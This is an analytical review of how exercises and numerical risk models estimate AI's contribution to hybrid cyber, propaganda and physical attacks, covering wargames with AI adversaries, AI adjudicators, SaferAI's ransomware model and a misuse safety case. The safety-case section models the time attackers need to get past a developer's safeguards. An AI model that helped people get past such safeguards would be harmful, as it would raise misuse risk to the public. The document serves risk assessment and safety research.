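Exercises are the main public method for studying how people deal with cyberattacks, false information and physical disruption together. Model tests usually have no defenders, and trials mostly cover one kind of task. The Joint Research Centre's *Exercise Report* describes an exercise in Sweden in November 2025, where 116 people from 21 nations and 56 organisations practised for hybrid threats to Arctic energy supplies. They worked in four groups, on infrastructure, crisis response, public communication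 and maritime regulation. Luleå University of Technology (2025) hosted a NATO exercise on renewable energy that September, with about 150 participants. It included drone attacks and network intrusion.

Hybrid scenarios are hard even for professionals. A British officer at another NATO exercise told The Record that people in the military like to imagine they would be in charge, but that a hybrid scenario with disinformation "really stretches you".

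### How an exercise runs

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) sets out what a professional wargame needs and how each part can go wrong. The study came from CNA, a US research organisation, and the Naval War College. Organisers begin with an objective, write a scenario to suit it and then assign roles. By convention, Blue is the friendly side, Red is the adversary and White is the control team that runs the game.

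The control team describes the starting situation to each side, usually leaving out some facts. Players then make their moves. Blue might warn the public about a power cut while Red spreads a rumour about its cause. The control team decides what each move achieved, tells each side what it would realistically know, and starts the next turn. Afterwards, analysts ask the players why they acted as they did. Stephen Downes-Martin, who worked on the study, estimated that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone records it immediately.

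Adjudication means deciding what a move achieved. In the 1820s, players of the Prussian game Kriegsspiel did this with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires used their own judgement because the rules were too slow, as Epstein explains in *Thumb on the scale* (2026). Handbooks now call the first approach rigid and the second free. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the adjudicator may change.

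### Ministers in an AI crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three tabletop exercises that RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila developed together. One exercise took place in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers each time.

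The exercise had two turns. In the first, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model the government had publicly backed, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so the ministers could no longer limit the attacks by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

Participants spent much of the discussion on how to recognise a crisis. Without an agreed threshold, they debated what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks and had no assessment of which systems were most exposed. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

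The same issues dominated all three sessions, which is better evidence than one session would give. But all three groups used the same script, which made some of the issues inevitable. For example, officials were bound to argue about acting against a national champion because the organisers had made the state its sponsor. The missing threshold is more informative, since participants could presumably have used one if their governments had agreed on it.

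The exercise provides no estimate of what AI added to the attacks, because its designers decided that criminals would use FlowGPT successfully and then studied how officials responded.

### Propaganda during a blackout

In June 2026, the Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* described an exercise at the centre that NATO and Ukraine run together in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Over three days of crises, the fictional country of Perantsa suffered a blackout, a flood and an attack on its banking system. Ukrainian officials playing Karti, its hostile neighbour, filled social media with AI-generated messages that blamed Perantsa's government for each crisis and offered help. The Perantsa team responded with appeals for unity and warnings against looting.

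A panel of academics and disinformation specialists scored the contest. Karti lost narrowly in two of the three scenarios, according to the Financial Times, which gives no result for the other. FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, reports that NATO's teams successfully defended critical infrastructure in two of the three. That wording suggests a test of keeping the power on, but in the newspaper's account the teams competed over what the public would believe during a blackout.

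The exercise can't separate the effect of AI from that of the people using it. Yvonne Rötter, a lieutenant colonel in the German military, which paid for the simulation, said that the Ukrainians were more creative, worked faster and had better AI skills. They also knew Russian propaganda from experience. A team with these advantages might have done nearly as well without AI.

Rötter suggested that Karti may have lost because it didn't keep to a few core messages. A Ukrainian participant objected that Russia's core messages change every day. If both are right, the judges marked Karti down for varying its messages as Russia does.

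The judges also had to stand in for a frightened population. Alexandru Fotescu, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, pointed out that a game can't recreate the emotions of a war in which people fear for their lives. The scores therefore measure what specialists thought of the messages, which may differ from what people sitting in the dark would have done after reading them.

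### AI in the adversary's seat

Two other exercises used AI to play the adversary. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is named after an AI agent that CSIS trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. On 21 July 2026, the agent played China in an imagined 2027 crisis over Taiwan. Republican and Democratic members of two US House committees played the United States.

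Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten areas, five of them conventional infrastructure and five related to AI. A side won an area by having three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, the agent shifted its attacks in response to the defenders' choices. CSIS concludes that the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing.

An agent can do well under these rules without playing much like Beijing. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two in every area. An attacker who can see this can win four areas by putting five tokens in each. A simple rule could do that without drawing on Chinese doctrine. To show that the training mattered, CSIS would need to compare the agent with such a rule and with human specialists playing China, but its account includes neither comparison.

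The number of areas the attacker wins also depends on the three-token margin. With the same 20 tokens, the attacker could win six areas if a lead of one were enough, but only two if it needed a lead of five. The scoring also counts tokens separately in each area, so it leaves out any extra harm from acting in two areas at once, which is the effect that makes hybrid campaigns worth studying. Players and organisers can still discuss that harm.

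In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) is more cautious about a similar experiment. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had an ordinary version of ChatGPT play Russia in an Arctic crisis, against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The institute gave the model instructions on Russian priorities, the influence of different institutions and the risks of escalation. In each of five turns, the model had to make one national decision, which could combine military, diplomatic, economic and information measures.

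The attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged how plausible the model's behaviour was. They found it coherent, and some of its moves divided the allies, as a real adversary would hope to do. The experts' main complaint about its character was that it was too rational. It made no nuclear threats, sent no personal messages between leaders and never reacted out of proportion. Wolfe attributes this partly to the designers' instructions, which penalised escalation.

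The model also made factual mistakes. It justified an exclusion zone with a treaty that doesn't provide for one, and the Latvian attaché noticed. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. A newer model might make fewer such mistakes.

The model's unrealistic efficiency may be harder to correct. The simulated Russia produced coordinated packages of measures every turn, without the supply problems, corruption and misunderstandings that hamper the real one. Anyone using this game to study hybrid campaigns would probably overestimate them, because getting separate organisations to act together may be the hardest part of running one.

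The reviewers knew they were judging an AI. A stronger test would mix the model's moves with those of human specialists and ask reviewers to rate them without knowing which was which. Even then, the ratings would measure only how convincing experts find the moves. Wolfe accepts that the accuracy of a simulated adversary is inherently difficult to check.

In both games, AI replaced the people who would normally play the adversary, which may make exercises cheaper and easier to repeat. Neither game was designed to show how much AI would help the real China or Russia. A government could use such a game to learn a lot about an adversary that uses no AI.

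### How AI's effect gets into the game

| Exercise | Role of AI | What determined the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues | Criminals misuse a fictional model | The script, followed by officials' discussion |
| Bydgoszcz | Karti's players write messages with it | Judges' scores |
| CSIS | An agent plays China | A fixed rule about tokens |
| Wolfe | ChatGPT plays Russia | Players' responses, with experts rating plausibility |

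None of the reports on these exercises includes a comparison without AI. The Bydgoszcz exercise comes closest to showing AI's contribution, because its players actually used AI to write messages. Even there, the organisers assumed that the blackout had happened and the messages had reached the public.

Designers can hardly avoid making some assumptions. A working group of the Military Operations Research Society found that it is hard to specify what a new technology will do alongside everything else in a game, and that the technology's owners are sometimes unwilling to commit to specific effects (*Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017). The group recommends a sensitivity analysis, which means changing a doubtful assumption to see whether the result changes. The calculation with different token margins is a small example of this.

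Outdated assumptions can go unnoticed in a wargame. In an essay printed with *Wargame Pathologies*, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College describes a student game in which the commanders of the Blue air force kept complaining about their results. The staff eventually discovered that the software gave their aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, because that part of it predated pilots' night-vision equipment.

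Assumptions about AI go out of date quickly. A wargame designer who relied on RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots would have had attackers fail at the harder tasks. RAND's retest, published a month after the trial, suggested that attackers would succeed at them.

### How much depends on the adjudicator

AI can also affect a wargame through adjudication. Epstein studied nine games from the Long Game Project, which runs exercises with AI referees and with which he is affiliated. Players stated how likely each action was to succeed and listed points for and against it. Under the rules, these determined the target for a roll of a 20-sided die.

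For example, a player claims a 60% chance. The rulebook sets a target of 9, which 12 of the die's 20 faces meet. The player has also listed two more points in favour than against, so the rules add 2 to the roll. A roll of 7 or more is now enough, so the real chance is 70%.

If the player then adds "we have an AI model" to the points in favour, the bonus becomes 3, a roll of 6 or more succeeds, and the chance of success rises to 75%. The rule adds 5 percentage points for AI, although nobody has checked what the model can do. An adjudicator using free judgement might add nothing, or 30 points.

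Epstein tested how much the results depend on the method by having AI judges rule again on 378 actions, using the original dice rolls. A judge repeating its own rulings changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when it started from the rulebook's number, but 14% to 16% when it set the target itself.

The total number of successes can hide changes in individual results. A panel of four AI judges disagreed with the rulebook on 40 actions but produced only eight more successes than the rulebook did, so it must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. In a game where one action determines what happens next, changing the result of that action could matter more than all the other changes.

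One of the exercise's published findings was that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work. This finding depended on only 15 rulings. The agents took up the work in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. A finding based on 190 rulings was much more stable.

The study has no human umpires and no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show which method is most accurate. Human umpires may be more or less consistent than these judges. Still, organisers could follow Epstein's advice to report how many rulings each conclusion depends on, which requires only their own records.

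### The same game without AI

A matched game would measure AI's contribution more directly. Organisers would run the same scenario several times, giving Red an AI model in some games and only its usual tools in the others. They would randomly assign players to the two versions and choose in advance which outcomes to measure, such as how long Blue takes to agree on a response. Blue and the adjudicators should not know whether Red has the model, though fluent messages arriving every few seconds might reveal this.

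Even this would measure only the effects of AI that occur during the game, such as faster planning or better messages. If Red uses AI to attack a computer network, the adjudicators still have to decide whether the attack works. They could take success rates from trials with people, but the uncertainties in those trials would then carry over to the game's results.

Each game counts as only one result, as in a trial of teams, so a study would need many games. Suppose Red wins 5 of 10 games without AI and 8 of 10 with it. The gap is 30 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 70, so AI might have made no difference. With 15 to 20 senior officials in each game, as in RAND Europe's tabletops, those 20 games would need 300 to 400 of them.

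Organisers could recruit fewer players by having each team play twice, once against an adversary with AI and once against one without it. The second game would need a different scenario, because players would handle a crisis better if they had seen it before. Half the teams would also have to face the adversary with AI first, so that practice didn't favour either condition. The organisers of the Bydgoszcz exercise already had three scenarios and could have removed AI from one of them, although a flood and a bank hack differ in too many other ways for one such comparison to establish much.

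AI players would make it practical to repeat a game hundreds of times, which would reduce the effect of chance but not any error in how the AI represents people. A thousand games with Red Kraken would show precisely how Red Kraken behaves, but Beijing might behave differently. Epstein mentions earlier studies that compared AI players' choices with those of human experts. Such comparisons can show where an AI's choices differ from people's, at least for the kinds of people who take part.

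As of early December 2026, no public exercise appears to have run the same hybrid scenario with and without AI. The NATO exercise that Kovacs describes included AI agents, but there appears to be no public comparison with teams working without them.

### One play, with chosen players

Most large exercises happen only once. Downes-Martin and colleagues list this among the warning signs that a game may mislead its sponsor, because nobody can check whether different players would have reached a different result. Other signs include sponsors who think they already know the answer, players under pressure to deliver a result, and interested parties on the adjudication or analysis team. These signs don't prove that a game is flawed.

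CSIS built Red Kraken, ran the exercise and reported on it, and it recommends that Congress fund more games with AI agents. Such games may well be useful, but an outside team should check the agent before anyone relies on it. At Bydgoszcz, a panel of specialists did the scoring, which is better, although the panel's view of what makes good propaganda still affected who won.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 plays of Intelligence Rising, a game about states and companies racing to develop advanced AI. Cyber espionage was common across the games, and cooperation was difficult. Patterns over 43 games are less likely to be due to one unusual group of players, but they could still come from the rules, which stayed largely the same. The findings are also the recollections of the game's own three senior facilitators.

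The choice of players also affects results. Weuve and colleagues would let a former ambassador play the president in a large political game, but not a junior naval officer, because people in unfamiliar roles tend to concentrate on the details they know. By that standard, it is reasonable to have senior officials play ministers. Players can behave differently when their superiors are watching. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, warns that psychological biases and bureaucratic pressures affect experienced officers too.

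Good players may learn the game instead of the situation it represents. One naval officer noticed that a computerised training game switched from two-minute to 30-second turns when missiles were approaching. He kept his radar off until the turns became shorter, then switched it on and shot the missiles down, a tactic that would have been useless at sea.

### Issues, not probabilities

Many practitioners would reply that games were never meant to do much of what these critics ask of them. Weuve and colleagues compare analyzing a wargame to studying history, and say the analysis produces "issues raised, not lessons learned". In their view, a sponsor who declares that a game validated an idea has probably drawn the wrong conclusion.

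In an essay for the Military Operations Research Society's group, John Hanley writes that a single play of a wargame can't predict the result of the next, just as one baseball game can't predict the score of another. But he argues that games played only once have often revealed the factors that decide a battle or campaign. Players discuss many possible moves before choosing one, so they learn about more than the path they take. They may also discover that a plan can't work, which is useful to know even without a probability.

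Exercises are a good way to find failures of coordination and untested assumptions. A government can check whether it has agreed on a threshold for declaring an AI crisis and whether anyone has assessed which systems are exposed. If either is missing, the exercise has found a real gap, even though the scenario's FlowGPT doesn't exist.

The defence holds only if reports keep to what happened in the game. FDD's brief cites Rötter's remark that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other" to support its claim that NATO's teams coordinated poorly in Bydgoszcz. In the Financial Times, the remark is about government departments in general, including Germany's, and helps explain why Berlin supports such exercises. Coordination may be poor, but the quotation is weak evidence that the exercise revealed it.

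Rubel suggests checking whether a report describes events that the game produced or merely what people said. By that test, the tabletops on FlowGPT and the Arctic energy exercise, whose participants agreed on 44 takeaways, were closer to structured discussions than to wargames. Discussion is a sensible way to collect officials' concerns but much weaker evidence of how they would act, since people can agree around a table to share information they would withhold in a crisis.

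Exercises can still help to interpret measurements of uplift. Suppose a government needs two days to decide who is in charge and what to tell the public. If AI shortens a campaign from ten days to five, officials still have time to respond, but a cut from three days to one would end the campaign before they could decide. A trial could measure the time attackers save, but the importance of that saving depends on how long officials take to decide. An exercise can give a rough estimate of that delay, though officials may agree faster when nobody will blame them for the result.

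## Numerical risk models of whole operations

A risk model can combine the number of attackers, their chance of success, the damage they do and the time a government needs to respond into one calculation of expected harm. Researchers estimate each quantity with and without AI, then compare the totals.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is probably the most detailed public example. It was published in December 2025 by SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, and covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the method. SaferAI also defended the method against a critic in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong.

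### Building the estimate

SaferAI started with scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations. The team kept nine that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change noticeably because of AI. The last condition suits a study of AI, but it means the average rise across the nine would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

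The annual risk in each scenario is the product of four factors:

risk = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

One scenario concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a small company's data and demand payment. Without AI, the team assumed 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million of damage a year. Multiplication suits a forecast of harm, whereas Guru and colleagues added their scores because they wanted to decide which accounts deserved attention.

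The chance of success is also a product, found by multiplying the chances of success at each step. SaferAI based the steps of each attack on ATT&CK, and all of them have to succeed. Experts estimated the chance of success at each step assuming the attacker had succeeded at the one before. This avoids one problem with the two-stage arithmetic in "Why tests of separate parts can misjudge the whole", which works only if success at one stage is unrelated to success at the other.

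The baseline figures came from police and government reports, security companies' surveys and past cases. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works, at least for cybersecurity. The test shows that the expert read the estimates carefully, but the expert would probably have missed an error that most specialists share.

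SaferAI then used two benchmarks to link these factors to AI. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. Experts answered questions of the form "if this is the hardest task an AI can reliably solve, how likely is this attacker to succeed at this step?" They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

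SaferAI collected the answers using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates anonymously, see what the others think and then revise their own. Nine experts estimated alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters, and then estimated again.

SaferAI combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on others. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and calculates the total harm. It repeats these steps many thousands of times to produce a spread of possible totals. Using one expert's answers for each calculation matters because an expert who expects AI to help with one part of an attack may expect it to help with the others too.

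### Results from people and from AI

The Delphi process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the panel with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then looked for implausible values.

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two (espionage and ransomware against large companies). The estimates were generally higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve both benchmarks completely. The table shows the AI estimators' figures for annual damage from ransomware against small companies.

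| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The highest figure in the first row is about 200 times the lowest. That range is far wider than the difference between the two rows, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

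The small gap between the $102 million baseline and the $103 million figure doesn't show that AI added almost nothing, because the two were calculated differently. The baseline comes from multiplying best guesses together, while $103 million is the most likely value in a very lopsided distribution. SaferAI compares means, and a few very large values can pull a mean far above the most likely value.

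The same property helps to explain the two scenarios in which harm fell. The AI estimators thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down some attackers, which is possible. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a lowest value of $1 million, a most likely value of $2 million and a highest value of $15 million, giving a mean of $4 million. If an estimator accounting for AI raises the most likely value to $2.5 million but lowers the highest to $7 million, the mean falls to $3 million. The calculated risk goes down even though the estimator's best guess is that AI makes attacks more damaging. At least part of the fall in those two scenarios may therefore come from how the estimators expressed uncertainty.

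Human and AI estimates could be compared only for ransomware against small companies. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of actors, the attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 2.7% as large. The human experts expected a much larger overall rise in risk than the AI did, in some cases more than ten times larger. If they were right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios, which came only from the AI, may be far too low.

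The human estimates had problems too. SaferAI invited 43 experts and nine accepted, perhaps because they were more interested in AI than the rest. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. The mean of the panel's results was higher than at least three quarters of the sampled values, so a minority of very high values raised it substantially. For example, if eight experts expected $100 million of damage and the ninth expected $2 billion, the mean would be about $311 million.

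### Which factors account for the rise

SaferAI divided the change in risk among the four factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit. The method normally changes the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. SaferAI first took logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the order makes no difference.

Suppose AI multiplies the number of actors by 1.5, the chance of success by 2 and the damage by 1.2, and leaves attempts per actor unchanged. The risk becomes 3.6 times as large. On the logarithmic scale, the chance of success accounts for 54% of the rise, the number of actors for 32% and the damage for 14%.

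No single factor was the main cause of the change in risk across all nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be negligible or even reduce the risk in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, because the AI estimators predicted that attackers would worry about getting caught or lack the infrastructure for many more attempts. These percentages measure each factor's share of the change, not the size of the change, so a factor could account for most of a tiny rise.

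SaferAI also found that all four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty. Better data on just one of them, such as the number of attackers, would therefore leave much of the uncertainty.

### Benchmark scores as a stand-in for ability

In late 2025, the best AI solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. To enter such results in the network, SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty and assumed that each AI could solve every task up to a certain rank and none beyond it. Real results are less orderly. On BountyBench, the best agent had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. SaferAI added these ranks together, found that the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks gave a similar total, and treated the agent as able to solve those 14. It had solved only two of them, along with three much harder tasks. The experts were therefore estimating the effects of an AI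 with different abilities from the real agent's. SaferAI acknowledges that the procedure is imperfect.

Neither benchmark tests persuasion, but SaferAI still used one of them, Cybench, to estimate how AI affects whether victims pay. The experts disagreed widely about this effect. Some thought a strong AI could negotiate better or find more valuable data to threaten victims with. Others replied that payment depends on company policy, and that newer AI models can be excellent at technical work without being much better at writing. The lack of a persuasion benchmark would be a bigger problem in a hybrid campaign, where persuasion may be half of the operation.

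Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks that the best AI was still far from solving, because a test that every leading model passes can't show which is better. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and a model that breaks into AISI's Zero Energy network in every run, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, has probably gone beyond most of what Cybench and BountyBench measure. Once an AI solves both benchmarks, the risk estimate stops rising, even if later models are more capable.

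The LessWrong critic, who posts as Fabien, made a similar objection, doubting that one can infer much about Claude Mythos Preview's potential impact from its benchmark scores. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and said it was working on adding cyber ranges, incident records and other evidence. This should help, although experts will still have to judge what success on a range implies for a real criminal group.

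SaferAI accepts that controlled trials, like the one by Aguirre and colleagues, would ideally replace some of these judgements. But it argues that trials are expensive, cannot be run with real state attackers, and can only test AI that already exists, while experts can estimate the effect of a benchmark score that no AI has yet reached. That was an advantage in 2025, but it lasts only until an AI reaches the top of the benchmark's scale.

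### Attackers and defenders who react

Experts estimated the steps of an attack in sequence, but SaferAI treated the four main factors as independent. They may not be, because a profitable kind of attack may attract more criminals, and costly attacks may lead companies to improve their defences.

Expected harm depends on how the number of attacks and the damage per attack are related, even if the range of each stays the same. Suppose there could be either 100 or 300 successful attacks in a year, each causing either $1 million or $3 million of damage, with both values of each equally likely. If the number of attacks and the damage per attack are independent, the expected harm is $400 million. If profitable attacks attract criminals, so that the high values always occur together, it is $500 million. If heavy losses lead defenders to prevent more attacks, so that the high value of one always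 occurs with the low value of the other, it is $300 million.

SaferAI could have included these links, but it told Fabien that each one requires another estimate from experts who already have dozens to make, and that a poor estimate could do more harm than leaving the link out. This is reasonable when nobody knows whether the link raises or lowers the total. It is less persuasive for the response of defenders, which is one of the main things a government would want to know about. The risk model keeps defences fixed as AI improves, partly because SaferAI expects attackers to adopt AI faster. SaferAI told Fabien that the biggest drawback of its risk models is probably that they are static.

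SaferAI had not compared its estimates of AI's effect with real incidents either, but it did check the ransomware baseline against known payments. If other ransomware criminals earned as much per person as the groups in the scenario, the total would be about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that one company had counted for 2024. This is reassuring about the total but not about the estimated number of attempts or chance of success, because halving one and doubling the other would give the same result. AI might change those two factors very differently.

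### Narrow questions or one broad one

Fabien mainly suggested describing a new AI model to experts and asking them directly how much damage they expect. The experts could then allow for reactions by attackers and defenders that no fixed formula includes. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a broad question leads each expert to imagine a different situation. A single total also wouldn't show where the harm comes from, so it would be little help in deciding what to protect.

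Fabien answered that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and SaferAI's formula hides that disagreement by combining everyone's estimates in the same way. This seems right, and it would apply even more to a hybrid campaign, where how the parts fit together is the main unknown. SaferAI would like to use both approaches and compare them, but hasn't had the time or money.

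Some forecasts already use broad questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, combines a simple risk model with a survey. Worms are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. When respondents considered a world in which AI had enabled many more attackers to make the hardest part of a destructive worm, their median estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before the development of Claude Mythos.

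Both surveys mostly start from an ability instead of a benchmark score, so the experts don't have to convert a score, which is difficult. But the results are conditional. A fivefold rise "if AI can do this" becomes a forecast only once someone has shown that AI can do it and that attackers will have access to that AI.

### The uplift model in a safety case

SaferAI also assumed that no safeguards stop attackers from using an AI's full capabilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) focuses on safeguards. Its "uplift model" converts the time testers need to get past a developer's safeguards into an estimate of harm.

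It compares the risk with the protected AI to the risk with no such AI at all. In each case, the risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. AI changes *p*(*t*) by letting people get further in the same time, and safeguards take some of that time away again.

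Suppose 100 people a year attempt something harmful. Half give up after one month and half after three. Without AI, nobody succeeds in one month and 2% succeed in three, so one attempt a year succeeds. With an AI that has no safeguards, 4% succeed in one month and 10% in three, so seven attempts succeed. Now suppose that getting past safeguards takes two of every three days. Someone who spends three months has one month left for the task, so their chance of success is 4%. Someone who spends one month has about ten days left, and we can assume they fail. Two attempts succeed, so the AI with safeguards adds one success a year instead of six.

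Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and list its assumptions, including some they say are false. The number of attempts is fixed, attempts don't affect one another, and AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. An AI that persuaded more people to try would add nothing to *R* unless the developer also raised *a*, whereas SaferAI's model has a separate factor for the number of actors. Clymer and colleagues say a developer can choose cautious values, so that any error exaggerates the risk, but they warn that too much caution would raise false alarms.

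Another reason this calculation doesn't cover hybrid campaigns is that the safety case considers novices with less than $30,000 who follow one route to harm. It relies on a separate claim that the AI can't raise the risk above the threshold in any other way, which experts have to support with tests of what the AI can do. If an experienced organisation used the AI to coordinate people and tools it already had, *R* would not include the AI's effect, however carefully the developer had measured the safeguards.

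### What a joint estimate would lack

As of early December 2026, no published numerical model appears to combine cyber, influence and physical operations in one estimate of harm. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists separate 2026 reports on the power grid, computer worms and cybercrime damages. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover both cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but with a separate risk model for each scenario. They don't claim it works for risks whose effects spread gradually through society.

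In two of SaferAI's scenarios, attackers cause physical disruption by interfering with the electricity supply through computer networks, without needing to enter a building. They also want to weaken public trust, but SaferAI counts only economic damage, so a blackout that caused a political crisis would get the same score as an equally expensive one that did not.

SaferAI had difficulty modelling even two linked cyber operations. In one scenario, a group steals access to computers and sells it to other criminals, who do most of the damage. SaferAI examined the theft in detail but could only roughly estimate what the buyers did. It suggests linking separate risk models in future, which would require knowing how often one operation leads to another. Those links are harder to observe in a hybrid campaign because the organisers hide them.

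A joint estimate would need a count of campaigns under common direction, including failed ones, and public records can't provide that count. It would also need evidence of how the parts affect one another. Cyber, influence and physical operations can be combined in three pairs or all together, and researchers would have to compare each combination with and without AI. No public experiment appears to have made this comparison for even one pair. Adding up the results of three separate risk models would assume that the parts don't interact.

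A model would also need a common unit for harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* examines 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs and builds its own from the better evidence. It leaves out reputational damage, stolen intellectual property and effects on national security because they are hard to measure. These may be the very effects a hybrid campaign is meant to have. An analyst could put a price on lost trust in an election, but the total might then depend more on that price than on what AI contributed.

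Experts could supply guesses for the missing figures, as they did for SaferAI. But few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, and fewer still would also understand propaganda and sabotage. SaferAI's panel had years of ransomware cases to refer to, yet its members still disagreed, most of all about quantities such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage.

Some campaigns may have no baseline. If nobody has attempted a particular kind of operation, the numbers of actors and attempts are both zero, and multiplying them by any uplift still gives zero. SaferAI recognises this problem for attackers who take on targets that were previously beyond them, and says that it requires a different kind of estimate. The same problem would arise if AI allowed a small group to run a combination of operations that only a state could manage before.
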